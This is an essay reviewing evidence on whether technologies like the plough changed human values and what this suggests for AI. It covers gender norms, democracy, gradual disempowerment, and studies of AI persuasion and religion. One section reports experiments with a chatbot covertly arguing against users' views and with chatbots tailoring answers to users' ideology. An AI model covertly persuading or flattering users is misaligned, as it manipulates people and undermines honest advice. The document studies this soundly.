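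The prehistorian Almudena Hernando accepts the data but thinks gender norms last because the whole social order rests on them, not only because families teach them. On this view, the norm broke down in the Americas because colonisation destroyed the existing society. The evidence cannot separate the two explanations, since colonisation replaced both the people and their institutions at the same time.

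The evidence from teeth supports the claim that norms about women can last for centuries, but not that a farming tool created them, because nearly all of Europe ploughed. In WashU's *Research highlights gender bias persistence over centuries* (2023), Margit Tavits concludes that "rules and policies are not going to be enough" to undermine sexist beliefs. This goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not test the effect of any policy.

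### Norms that people dropped within a generation

Populations have abandoned old customs without being replaced by newcomers. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) write that the village of Peri on Manus, an island north of New Guinea, and the Polynesian island of Tikopia both completely changed their cultures within a generation of contact with Europeans. The anthropologist Margaret Mead lived in Peri in 1928 and returned in 1953 to find that people had deliberately given up much of their old way of life. Hundreds of thousands of American troops had passed through Manus during the Second World War.

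Tikopia had not changed completely by 1952, when Raymond Firth found chiefs still in authority and some of the old rituals still going on, more than twenty years after his first visit. Change can also go against the values that brought people together. English Puritans founded a colony on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in 1630, and turned to large-scale slavery and privateering before the Spanish captured it in 1641.

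Policy can change customs too. In some communities in Indonesia and Ghana, tradition decides whether a married daughter or son stays with the parents and supports them in old age. The economist Natalie Bau found in 2021 that these practices declined after governments introduced pensions, which reduced parents' need for this support.

Footbinding in China was old, painful and closely tied to marriage, yet it ended quickly in Ding county, south of Beijing. The sociologist Sidney Gamble found that 99% of women in the county born before 1890 had bound feet, while none of those born after 1919 did. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families could not stop on their own because a daughter with natural feet would struggle to find a husband. Reformers helped families stop together by forming associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons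 marry women with bound feet.

Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates proposed in 2017 that a change in technology was more important in ending footbinding. They interviewed elderly village women and argued that binding had kept young girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork. Factory-made yarn and cloth then made this work much less valuable. If they are right, footbinding ended partly because new technology removed its economic purpose, whereas the plough norm is thought to have outlasted the purpose it served. But reformers' campaigns and official bans came in the same decades as factory cloth, so the timing alone cannot show which ended the custom.

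## What the farming cases predict about AI and human values

If factory cloth helped to end footbinding, it did so by making girls' handwork less valuable. AI could do the same to many more kinds of work, including much desk work. The farming cases suggest how people's beliefs might then change, but only if ploughs and AI change beliefs in similar ways. Several scholars have proposed general theories of how technology changes values, and if one of them is right, it would justify reasoning from farming to AI.

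### Energy and values

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris offers the most ambitious theory in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that people everywhere care about values such as fairness and loyalty, but that how a society captures energy influences what people think those values require. Foragers can store little and have few possessions to fight over, so they tend to reject hierarchy, though they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming supports far larger populations, ruled by landlords and kings, and in Morris's account most farmers came to see inequality of rank, wealth and sex as right. Fossil-fuel economies do best with educated, mobile workers, and people in them tend to reject political and sexual inequality, accept some inequality of wealth and condemn violence more strongly.

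Values change through competition between societies. Those whose values suit their source of energy grow and spread, and others copy them or lose out. The same reasoning would apply to AI, even though it is not a source of energy, if it changed which societies do best. If a country could be rich and powerful without educated workers, the values that suit educated workers would lose their advantage.

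The book includes replies by four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris overstates how uniformly hierarchical farming societies were, and reads the assumptions of modern capitalism into the past. The historian Jonathan Spence thought such broad categories leave out what life was like. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and doubted that people could keep believing in a value if they thought it existed only to support their energy supply. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to our values if the whole system collapsed.

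Seaford's objection is the most damaging to any forecast. Morris puts rice and wheat farmers, hoe and plough farmers, and the subjects of Egyptian and Mesopotamian kings in the same category, so his theory cannot explain the differences between them. The theory is also based on only three kinds of society, and one of them, fossil-fuel societies, is about two centuries old.

### Pistols, pills and ploughs

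*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) looks for patterns on a smaller scale, in four cases of moral change. It argues that in one of them, pistols helped to end duelling in Britain. Duelling with swords took years of training that few people outside the aristocracy had. Pistols took less skill, so businessmen and tradesmen began to fight duels too, and the practice lost its value as a mark of gentlemanly honour.

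They identify five roles that technology can play:

- making new actions possible, as the contraceptive pill did
- changing what an action costs or gains
- destabilising an established norm, as pistols did
- creating a "moral niche", an environment in which some norms survive better than others
- giving activists or their opponents a tool

Their example of a moral niche is the plough, which favoured norms that kept men in the fields and women at home. They hesitate to call the result a moral revolution because nobody knows what people believed before the plough. They call it a "divergence" instead, meaning that ploughing and non-ploughing societies ended up with different norms.

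Their account of the plough relies on Alesina and colleagues' results, which they describe as small but "highly robust". They wrote before Conley and Kelly showed how easily geography can produce such results. They also chose cases in which technology seemed to matter, so we can't tell from their work how often a new technology leaves moral beliefs unchanged.

The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra give a more systematic list, in which technology changes morality through decisions, relationships and perception. Technology can add options or make existing ones easier or harder to choose. It can create new relationships, or change the expectations and balance of power within existing ones. It can also change how people see a situation. For example, ultrasound images made a fetus look like a separate patient.

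This list helps in noticing effects that might otherwise be overlooked, but it does not predict their direction. Danaher and Sætra give the example of the washing machine. Some researchers think such appliances freed women to take jobs, which in time led people to expect women to have them. Others think the machines raised standards of cleanliness and kept women just as busy at home.

### Four conditional predictions

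The farming cases add evidence about particular mechanisms, though its quality varies a lot. The table pairs each of four mechanisms with its closest AI equivalent. The last column gives a result that would suggest the mechanism is changing beliefs as well as behaviour.

| Mechanism | Farming case | Strength of evidence | Counterpart in AI | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work is valued | The plough and women's work | Good for who did the work, weak for lasting beliefs | AI takes over work that gives a group its income and standing | People think the group deserves less respect or influence, and still think so after its income recovers |
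| Who can seize the surplus | Irrigation and cereals | Mixed for government, weak for beliefs | A few companies or states control the systems that produce most income | Citizens lose influence where governments depend less on their work, and people who grow up there come to approve |
| How people regard minds they own and use | Herding | Weak | People spend their days giving orders to AI systems that seem to have minds | People assigned to such work become readier to think that some minds exist to serve others |
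| How much people need one another | Rice and shared irrigation | Fair for change within two or three generations, unknown for persistence | AI gives help that people used to get from relatives, neighbours and colleagues | People who need less help from friends also think they owe friends less |

We can't predict from the plough case which group would lose standing. Among the Tswana, an older rule about cattle determined who would plough, and existing rules about who may do what could matter just as much with AI. People who have high status now might lose it. If AI is better at drafting contracts than at nursing, lawyers could lose prestige and nurses could gain it. If machines did nearly all paid work, people might stop judging one another by their jobs, which many unemployed people would welcome.

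Whether a surplus from AI makes people more obedient to rulers probably depends on who can cut off the supply. A ruler can find and measure a data centre as easily as a field of ripe wheat, and can disconnect it more quickly, so AI run from data centres resembles farmland watered by one long canal. If many people can run capable AI systems on their own machines, AI is more like farmland watered by hundreds of small streams, and the prediction of more obedience should fail.

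The evidence on herding supports two opposite predictions. British livestock farmers felt less conflict about meat if they attributed fewer mental abilities to cows, so people who depend on AI might have a motive to deny that it could have feelings. But Mongolian herders who live closely with their animals see the relationship as reciprocal, and people who talk to an AI system every day might come to see their relationship with it the same way. Sætra suggests that people who work with robots may also start to think of humans as robot-like and treat human irrationality as a fault to correct. We can learn very little from herding about which of these outcomes to expect.

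In Ningxia, rice farmers favoured friends over strangers more strongly than wheat farmers did. This suggests that if AI makes people less dependent on their friends, they may become less loyal to them but also treat friends and strangers more equally. Norms might also become looser, because neighbours would have less reason to care whether everyone follows the same rules.

As with tea prices and daughters in China, the test for all four predictions is whether an attitude outlasts the incentive behind it. If parents began to look down on accounting because AI had halved its pay, and still did twenty years after pay recovered, their attitude would have become a belief that no longer depended on pay.

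### When nobody needs human workers

Some researchers expect AI to change more than who has status. They argue that many modern values survive because rulers and employers need people, and that AI could remove this need.

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls one version of this "value erosion". Whenever something people value gets in the way of winning a high-stakes contest, the contestants have a reason to sacrifice it. For example, a country that respects privacy may fall behind a rival that feeds everyone's data into its AI systems. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that technology only opens a door and that "military economic competition" forces people through it. Once one group gains an advantage this way, the others have to follow or lose their resources to it. The image of the door goes back to Lynn White, the historian of the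 heavy plough, who wrote that a new device does not compel anyone to enter.

Dafoe argues that the trend of people growing richer and freer under competition is only about two hundred years old, and that people's lives did not obviously improve when they took up farming. Industry made human labour more productive, and powerful states came to need educated citizens who supported them. AI could reverse this if it replaces workers more than it helps them. A better reason for optimism than this trend is that competition sometimes rewards values, as when carmakers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. But that protection depends on customers having money, which most people get from work.

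Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) applies similar reasoning to democracy. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for about two hundred. Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain its rise. They argue that elites accept democracy when they fear it less than they fear revolt.

Industry made democracy less frightening for elites because factories were harder to redistribute than land. Landless farmers could demand that the government divide up a large estate, which would still produce much the same crops. Dividing up a car factory would ruin it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industry also made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore, since they lived in cities, went on strike and served in mass armies.

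Garfinkel thinks full automation would undo both changes. Strikes would be pointless, and machines could put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class of people living on welfare could vote for radical redistribution without disrupting production. On this view, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialisation and automation. Garfinkel gave about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies.

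That figure is hard to justify. As one reader pointed out, some trends that lasted two centuries went on to last much longer, and nobody has counted how many did. Garfinkel's own examples include European witch-hunting, which died out after about two centuries, as well as Christianity and Islam, which still exist. The economic argument is more informative than counting past trends, but Garfinkel concedes that it leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases.

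*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state together. It notes that wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. People therefore influence the economy mostly by working and shopping, though nobody planned it that way. A government funded by taxes on wages also has much more reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content than one funded by taxes on AI profits.

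They argue that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others. Companies that replace workers with AI would grow richer and could spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. People might still be well off at first, through investments or welfare payments, while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems could use both more profitably.

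These are mainly arguments about power, and people can lose power without changing their minds. Someone who lives under constant surveillance may value privacy more than ever. Bentzen and colleagues found that irrigation potential was linked to much less democratic government but only slightly lower opinions of democracy. If AI has a similar effect, autocracy could spread among people who still believe in democracy. The irrigation evidence is too weak to show whether their grandchildren would believe in it too.

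### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of this transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change, which is slowly. For example, AI may find new drugs very fast, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They see institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles and the opposite view that societies should protect existing institutions from change.

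The two sides also disagree about how much work AI will take over. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) similarly denies that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If rulers continue to need human officials, those officials can still refuse orders.

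The farming cases suggest that institutions matter. Similar soils had different consequences for girls in northern and southern India, and Soviet management probably explains some of the differences between Siberian reindeer herders. Oil is a more recent parallel to AI profits because it can also fund a state that does not rely on taxes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

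However, if institutions delayed the replacement of human workers by forty years, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still apply, only forty years later. Delay helps only if people use the time to create other reasons for governments and companies to serve them, such as a legal right to a share of AI profits that governments cannot easily take away. Institutions can also preserve the wrong things, as Tswana inheritance rules did.

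### Where the analogy is weakest

Ploughs changed little over thousands of years, so children grew up with the same division of work as their grandparents, and a norm had time to form around it. AI systems change every few months. That pace should weaken any norm that depends on a stable arrangement of work. In Giuliano and Nunn's model, people stop following tradition altogether if the world changes often enough. Fast technological change may therefore unsettle beliefs without establishing lasting new ones.

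Tractors changed who did farm work in India in about a decade, but beliefs may take much longer to change. If each 25-year generation keeps 80% of a difference in attitudes after its cause has gone, only about 9% of the difference would disappear in the first ten years, which a survey could easily miss. Finding no change by 2035 would therefore not show that AI has no effect on values.

Researchers may also lack a comparison group. Research on the plough was difficult even though hundreds of societies had never used one. If nearly every country adopts AI within a decade or two, beliefs before and after will differ for many reasons, and there will be no large population without AI to show what would have happened otherwise. Groups that refuse AI, as the Amish might, will do so because of their beliefs, so comparing them with adopters would run into reverse causation.

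In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Slow adoption would let researchers compare workers' values in occupations that adopt AI early with those in occupations that adopt it late. But nurses and programmers, for example, had different values long before AI. A lottery that gave some workers access a year before their colleagues would therefore provide more convincing evidence, though only of short-term effects.

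AI also differs from the plough in who owns and controls it. A village carpenter could make a simple wooden plough, and no one could change every plough overnight, but a company that runs an AI system can change how it behaves for all its users at once. The plough thesis, in which millions of households separately reach the same arrangement, is therefore a poor model for AI. A canal with one headgate is a closer model, though even its owner could not change what the water did in each field.

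No farming tool could discuss ethics, either. Ploughs could influence beliefs only through work, wealth and power, whereas an AI system can tell a teenager whether women should have careers. A small change to the standard model of cultural transmission shows why this matters. As before, q is the share of people who hold a view and τ is a parent's chance of passing it on, here the same for all parents. Of the children who do not copy their parents, suppose that a share m learn from an AI system, which conveys the view with probability p, while the rest copy a random adult. The share in the next generation is

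q_next = q + (1 − τ) × m × (p − q)

Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another think women should stay at home. Half of all parents pass on their view, a fifth of the other children learn from AI, and the AI conveys this view 10% of the time. In the next generation the shares are 64% and 28%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. It would keep shrinking as both countries approached 10%, regardless of which tools their ancestors farmed with. If each country had its own AI system that reflected local opinion, the gap would last. The values of m and p are invented, but the example shows that AI could erase old differences between societies without changing anyone's work.

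Finally, people can anticipate how AI might change society, whereas the first farmers to use ox-drawn ploughs could not have read about how ploughing might change the family. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment neglect this foresight. In Jedlička's view, they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it, and they describe societies moving towards disaster without serious opposition. People act on what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. With AI, they might strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use it long before it could replace them.

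This is a fair criticism, but foresight does not always lead to resistance. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover more likely. They also argue that people might not notice the danger and organise against it, because economic pressure would affect politics and culture too. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely but not that it would succeed.

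Anticipation also makes it harder to infer cause from the order of events. If people begin to think less of human work because they expect machines to do it better, their beliefs will change before their jobs do. A researcher who later compared the dates could wrongly conclude that the change in values led people to adopt AI.

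## Early evidence on AI, automation and beliefs

People have used chatbots in large numbers only since late 2022, so no study can yet show an effect that lasts across generations. So far, researchers can measure whether people behave differently or give different answers after contact with AI, and how many months or years the difference lasts.

### Robots and belief in God

The longest records concern religion. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that people turn to gods partly for practical help, such as when they are ill or short of money. If machines seem to do things that no human could, people may feel less need for that help.

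They first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using polls of about two million people on whether religion was important in their daily lives. In countries with many industrial robots, religiosity fell by about 3% a decade, while in countries with few it barely changed. The pattern was similar across 110 American metropolitan areas, with religiosity falling faster where the number of robots was growing quickly.

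Few people in these polls can have worked beside a factory robot, so it is hard to see how robots would have changed their beliefs. Countries with many robots also differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for, such as the age of their populations. Jackson and colleagues report that the result held after they adjusted for spatial correlation, but common adjustments of this kind often leave too many false positives.

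Their data from New Zealand are more useful because they follow the same people over time. Between 2009 and 2020, 69,021 people took part in at least one round of a survey that covered their jobs and, in most rounds, whether they believed in God. The researchers scored each job by how important programming was to it. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation above average had 45% lower odds of believing in God than people in average-scoring jobs. If half of the people in average-scoring jobs believed, about 35% of those in the higher-scoring jobs would.

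Much of this gap probably reflects who becomes a programmer. Among people who answered at least six rounds, the link was only about a quarter as strong when the researchers compared the same person at different times, though it was still statistically significant. People who had held such jobs two rounds earlier were also less likely to believe, even after the researchers adjusted for their current job. This is the closest this research comes to showing a change in belief that outlasts contact with a technology. But the technology was programming, and most programmers in 2012 did not work with AI. People who are losing their faith may also be more willing to take a job among nonbelievers.

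Jackson and colleagues also followed 238 mostly Muslim workers for three weeks at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI. Workers who began with more exposure to AI later rated religion as less important to them over the past week, even after the researchers adjusted for how religious the workers had been. Three weeks is far too short to show a change of values.

In an experiment, 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or other sciences and rated how far each one raised or lowered their religious conviction. Those who read about AI gave lower ratings, and the difference was mainly among religious people. At best this is a passing change of opinion. People who are asked whether an article has weakened their faith may also guess what the researchers expect.

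Several of the same researchers then studied worshippers who heard sermons from robots, including at a Buddhist temple in Japan (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023, *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment*). People found the robots less credible than human preachers and were less committed to their religion afterwards. This suggests that a machine can be a poor teacher of religion, which is different from machines making gods unnecessary. A replication by another team would make the broader finding much more convincing.

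Many believers now use chatbots. According to Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI*, 48% of practising Christians in a 2026 poll trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* reports that they use it more often than most Americans do, and that only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to guide them. For *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, DeRose (2026) spoke to users including a conservative Christian in Texas and a practitioner of witchcraft in Virginia, and calls such users "a small but devoted group".

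These reports show a change in behaviour, though not necessarily in belief. A Christian who asks a chatbot about a Bible passage may become more devout, less devout or neither. But the reports do count against a simple version of the automation thesis, in which people who use AI have little interest in religion.

### How long a persuasive argument lasts

Experiments on persuasion give much clearer evidence of cause, because researchers randomly assign participants to conversation partners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

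The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while AI moved it by 12.9. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying how the AI had beaten them, but were still less persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs, and as slowly.

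The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, people gave about 21p more after talking to AI, and about 7p more after talking to a fundraiser, than after an unrelated chat.

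In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their policies once more.

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect after a median of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be zero) |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had faded. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Most of the opinion change these experiments measured was therefore temporary. The remaining 1.9 points are still notable because they came from a single short conversation with an AI.

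Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

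This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance. A more sensitive three-question measure did show a small effect. At the end, other participants had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their support moved by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But people who were likely to see more mentions were no more persuaded. People with the covert version were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

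The gap between 1 and 21 points exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as the effects in the British experiments did, about 3 points would remain after ten months. Another test by Velez and colleagues suggests a slower decline at first, since people paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it still showed about 60% of the effect three weeks later.

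Many Americans also have no firm view on basic income. Beliefs about God or a wife's duties are probably harder to change in adults, though perhaps not in children who are still forming them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but never more confident, even when the AI argued for what they already thought. If that holds for moral beliefs, AI could weaken old norms without replacing them.

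Influence on opinion also depends on who funds the persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AI campaigns could repeat their messages for months, as advertisers do, but ten conversations may not have ten times the effect of one.

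### One set of values, or everyone's own

AI could make societies more alike if it gave everyone similar advice. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models are now old. When the researchers told them to answer as someone from a particular country, their answers moved closer to local opinion for most countries.

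There is some evidence that such leanings affect what people write. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions included pizza and Christmas, and Indians who had them wrote more like Americans. This change in writing while using the tool does not show that their beliefs changed.

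AI advice can also shift moral judgements. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice was inconsistent, but people tended to follow whichever version they saw, and most said they would have judged the same way without it. The researchers asked for those judgements straight after the advice, so the shift may have been as short-lived as the opinions in the persuasion experiments.

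Other research suggests that chatbots may not make people's beliefs more alike, because they often agree with whoever is using them. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, found this tendency in all five chatbots they tested. Acosta (2026) reports in *Chatbots políticos* that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found that 21 newer models fitted their political answers to the user's ideology. Such a chatbot would tell people in traditional and liberal countries different things, so the gap in beliefs between those countries could last.

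Models may also favour whatever already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when researchers presented it as existing, but 34% of the time when they presented the same trade-off as new. If people took such advice on family or law, old norms might last longer.

All three findings concern what models write, which is not evidence of what their users believe. They also show why the direction of any effect is hard to predict, because a company can change how much its model agrees with users in the next update.

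### Less respect for sentient machines

The best record of attitudes to AI itself is a series of national surveys that the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began in 2021. The institute asks people how they would want others to treat AI systems that could feel. The figures come from *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026), except the 2021 figure for a ban, which comes from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

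| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI should be treated with respect | 75% | 64% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
| Creating sentient AI should be banned | 58% | 69% |
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 17% |

In 2026, 85% also wanted AI to be subservient to humans. People became more inclined to see emotions in AI between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, but by 2026 this tendency had returned to its 2021 level.

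This resembles the change Ingold described among herders, in which people who depend on other minds come to see them as subordinates. AI use may not be the cause, though. Americans also became much more worried about AI in these years, and people may not want to grant rights to something they fear. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it. But Pauketat and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI expressed more moral concern for it in the 2024 survey, which is compatible with concern falling across the country as a whole.

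The surveys cannot settle this because each round samples different people, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. The surveys show that national opinion has changed over five years, a longer period than any persuasion experiment has covered, but not that any individual changed their mind. Disapproval of rights for AI is only an opinion about AI. It would be evidence of a wider change in values if the same people also began to care less about the people who work for them, or about animals.

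Experience with AI might change people's beliefs about it less than one would expect. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans, and on average they still thought these systems would have very little consciousness. But answers about an imagined machine may not predict how people would treat one they had lived with for years.

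### Work, marriage and purpose

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of Americans in which 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% preferred the statement that it would free people to find greater purpose. In the same survey, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. These are forecasts about other people's lives, so they don't show that the respondents' own values have changed.

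Behaviour is changing faster. The share of adults using chatbots weekly rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, and 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers. Some said chatbots had given them better advice than family or friends might have. If people come to need their friends less, the rice theory predicts they will also feel they owe them less, but Rainie and Anderson did not ask about that.

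The most informative evidence on gender so far concerns factory robots. The economists Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella found that in American regions with more robots, men's income advantage over women shrank, fewer couples married, and more divorced or lived together unmarried. Robots took over work that had given men income and standing. The plough is supposed to have done the same to women. These are again changes in behaviour, not necessarily in belief. People may have come to value marriage less, or women may have wanted to marry as much as before but met fewer men with steady jobs.

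Chatbots have so far shown little sign of becoming mainly men's tools. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that, among ChatGPT users whose names could be classified as typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Among the people in OpenAI's data, no rule like the Tswana ban on women handling cattle kept women from using chatbots for long.

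### Records to make before everyone uses AI

A better test would survey the same people before and after they start using AI. Researchers should record when each person began using it and for what, since missing dates in the Ethnographic Atlas are one reason nobody can tell whether the plough or the norm came first. They should also keep asking about scarce jobs, obedience, duties to friends, the treatment of animals and AI. The wording and answer options must stay the same, because Egypt's answers became harder to compare when its surveys moved from three options to five.

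Surveys that track beliefs over time must also recruit participants the same way in each round. When Pauketat and colleagues ran the 2024 survey with both a nationally representative sample and a sample from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in one sample and 57% in the other. A researcher who switched from one type of sample to the other between rounds would find a large change of opinion even if opinion had stayed the same.

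The samples also need to be big. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

The share of people who hold the view is p. If p is about half and the difference is 2 percentage points, close to the effect of the AI's arguments that remained after ten months, n is about 9,800 people per group. Asking the same people beforehand multiplies n by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their earlier and later answers. In the New Zealand survey, the correlation for belief in God between the first and last rounds was 0.75, which would reduce n to about 4,300.

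Randomly assigning people to use AI would separate its effects from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't. Velez and colleagues have shown that researchers can run their own chatbot for thousands of people over three months. In a longer study, with everyone's consent, some people could receive an assistant that offers moral advice and others one that only sets out the considerations. The most important survey would take place a year after access ended, when participants no longer had any reason to keep agreeing with the assistant. Natural experiments may offer much less evidence. Italy's block on ChatGPT in spring 2023, for example, lasted only about four weeks.

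Children are more important to study than adults for learning whether changes in belief last. Researchers could interview parents and their teenage children separately, then interview the children again as adults, to see whether those who used AI heavily had kept fewer of their parents' moral and religious beliefs. Families who avoid AI will differ from other families in religion and much else, so researchers would need to know what the parents believed at the start.

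Anyone can download the data behind the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, and other surveys of values should be as open. Researchers should also archive the answers that AI systems give, for example by asking the most popular models the same few hundred moral questions every year, in many languages, and saving every reply. Companies withdraw old models, so a generation from now there may be no other way to find out what a chatbot told teenagers in 2026 about whether women should have careers.
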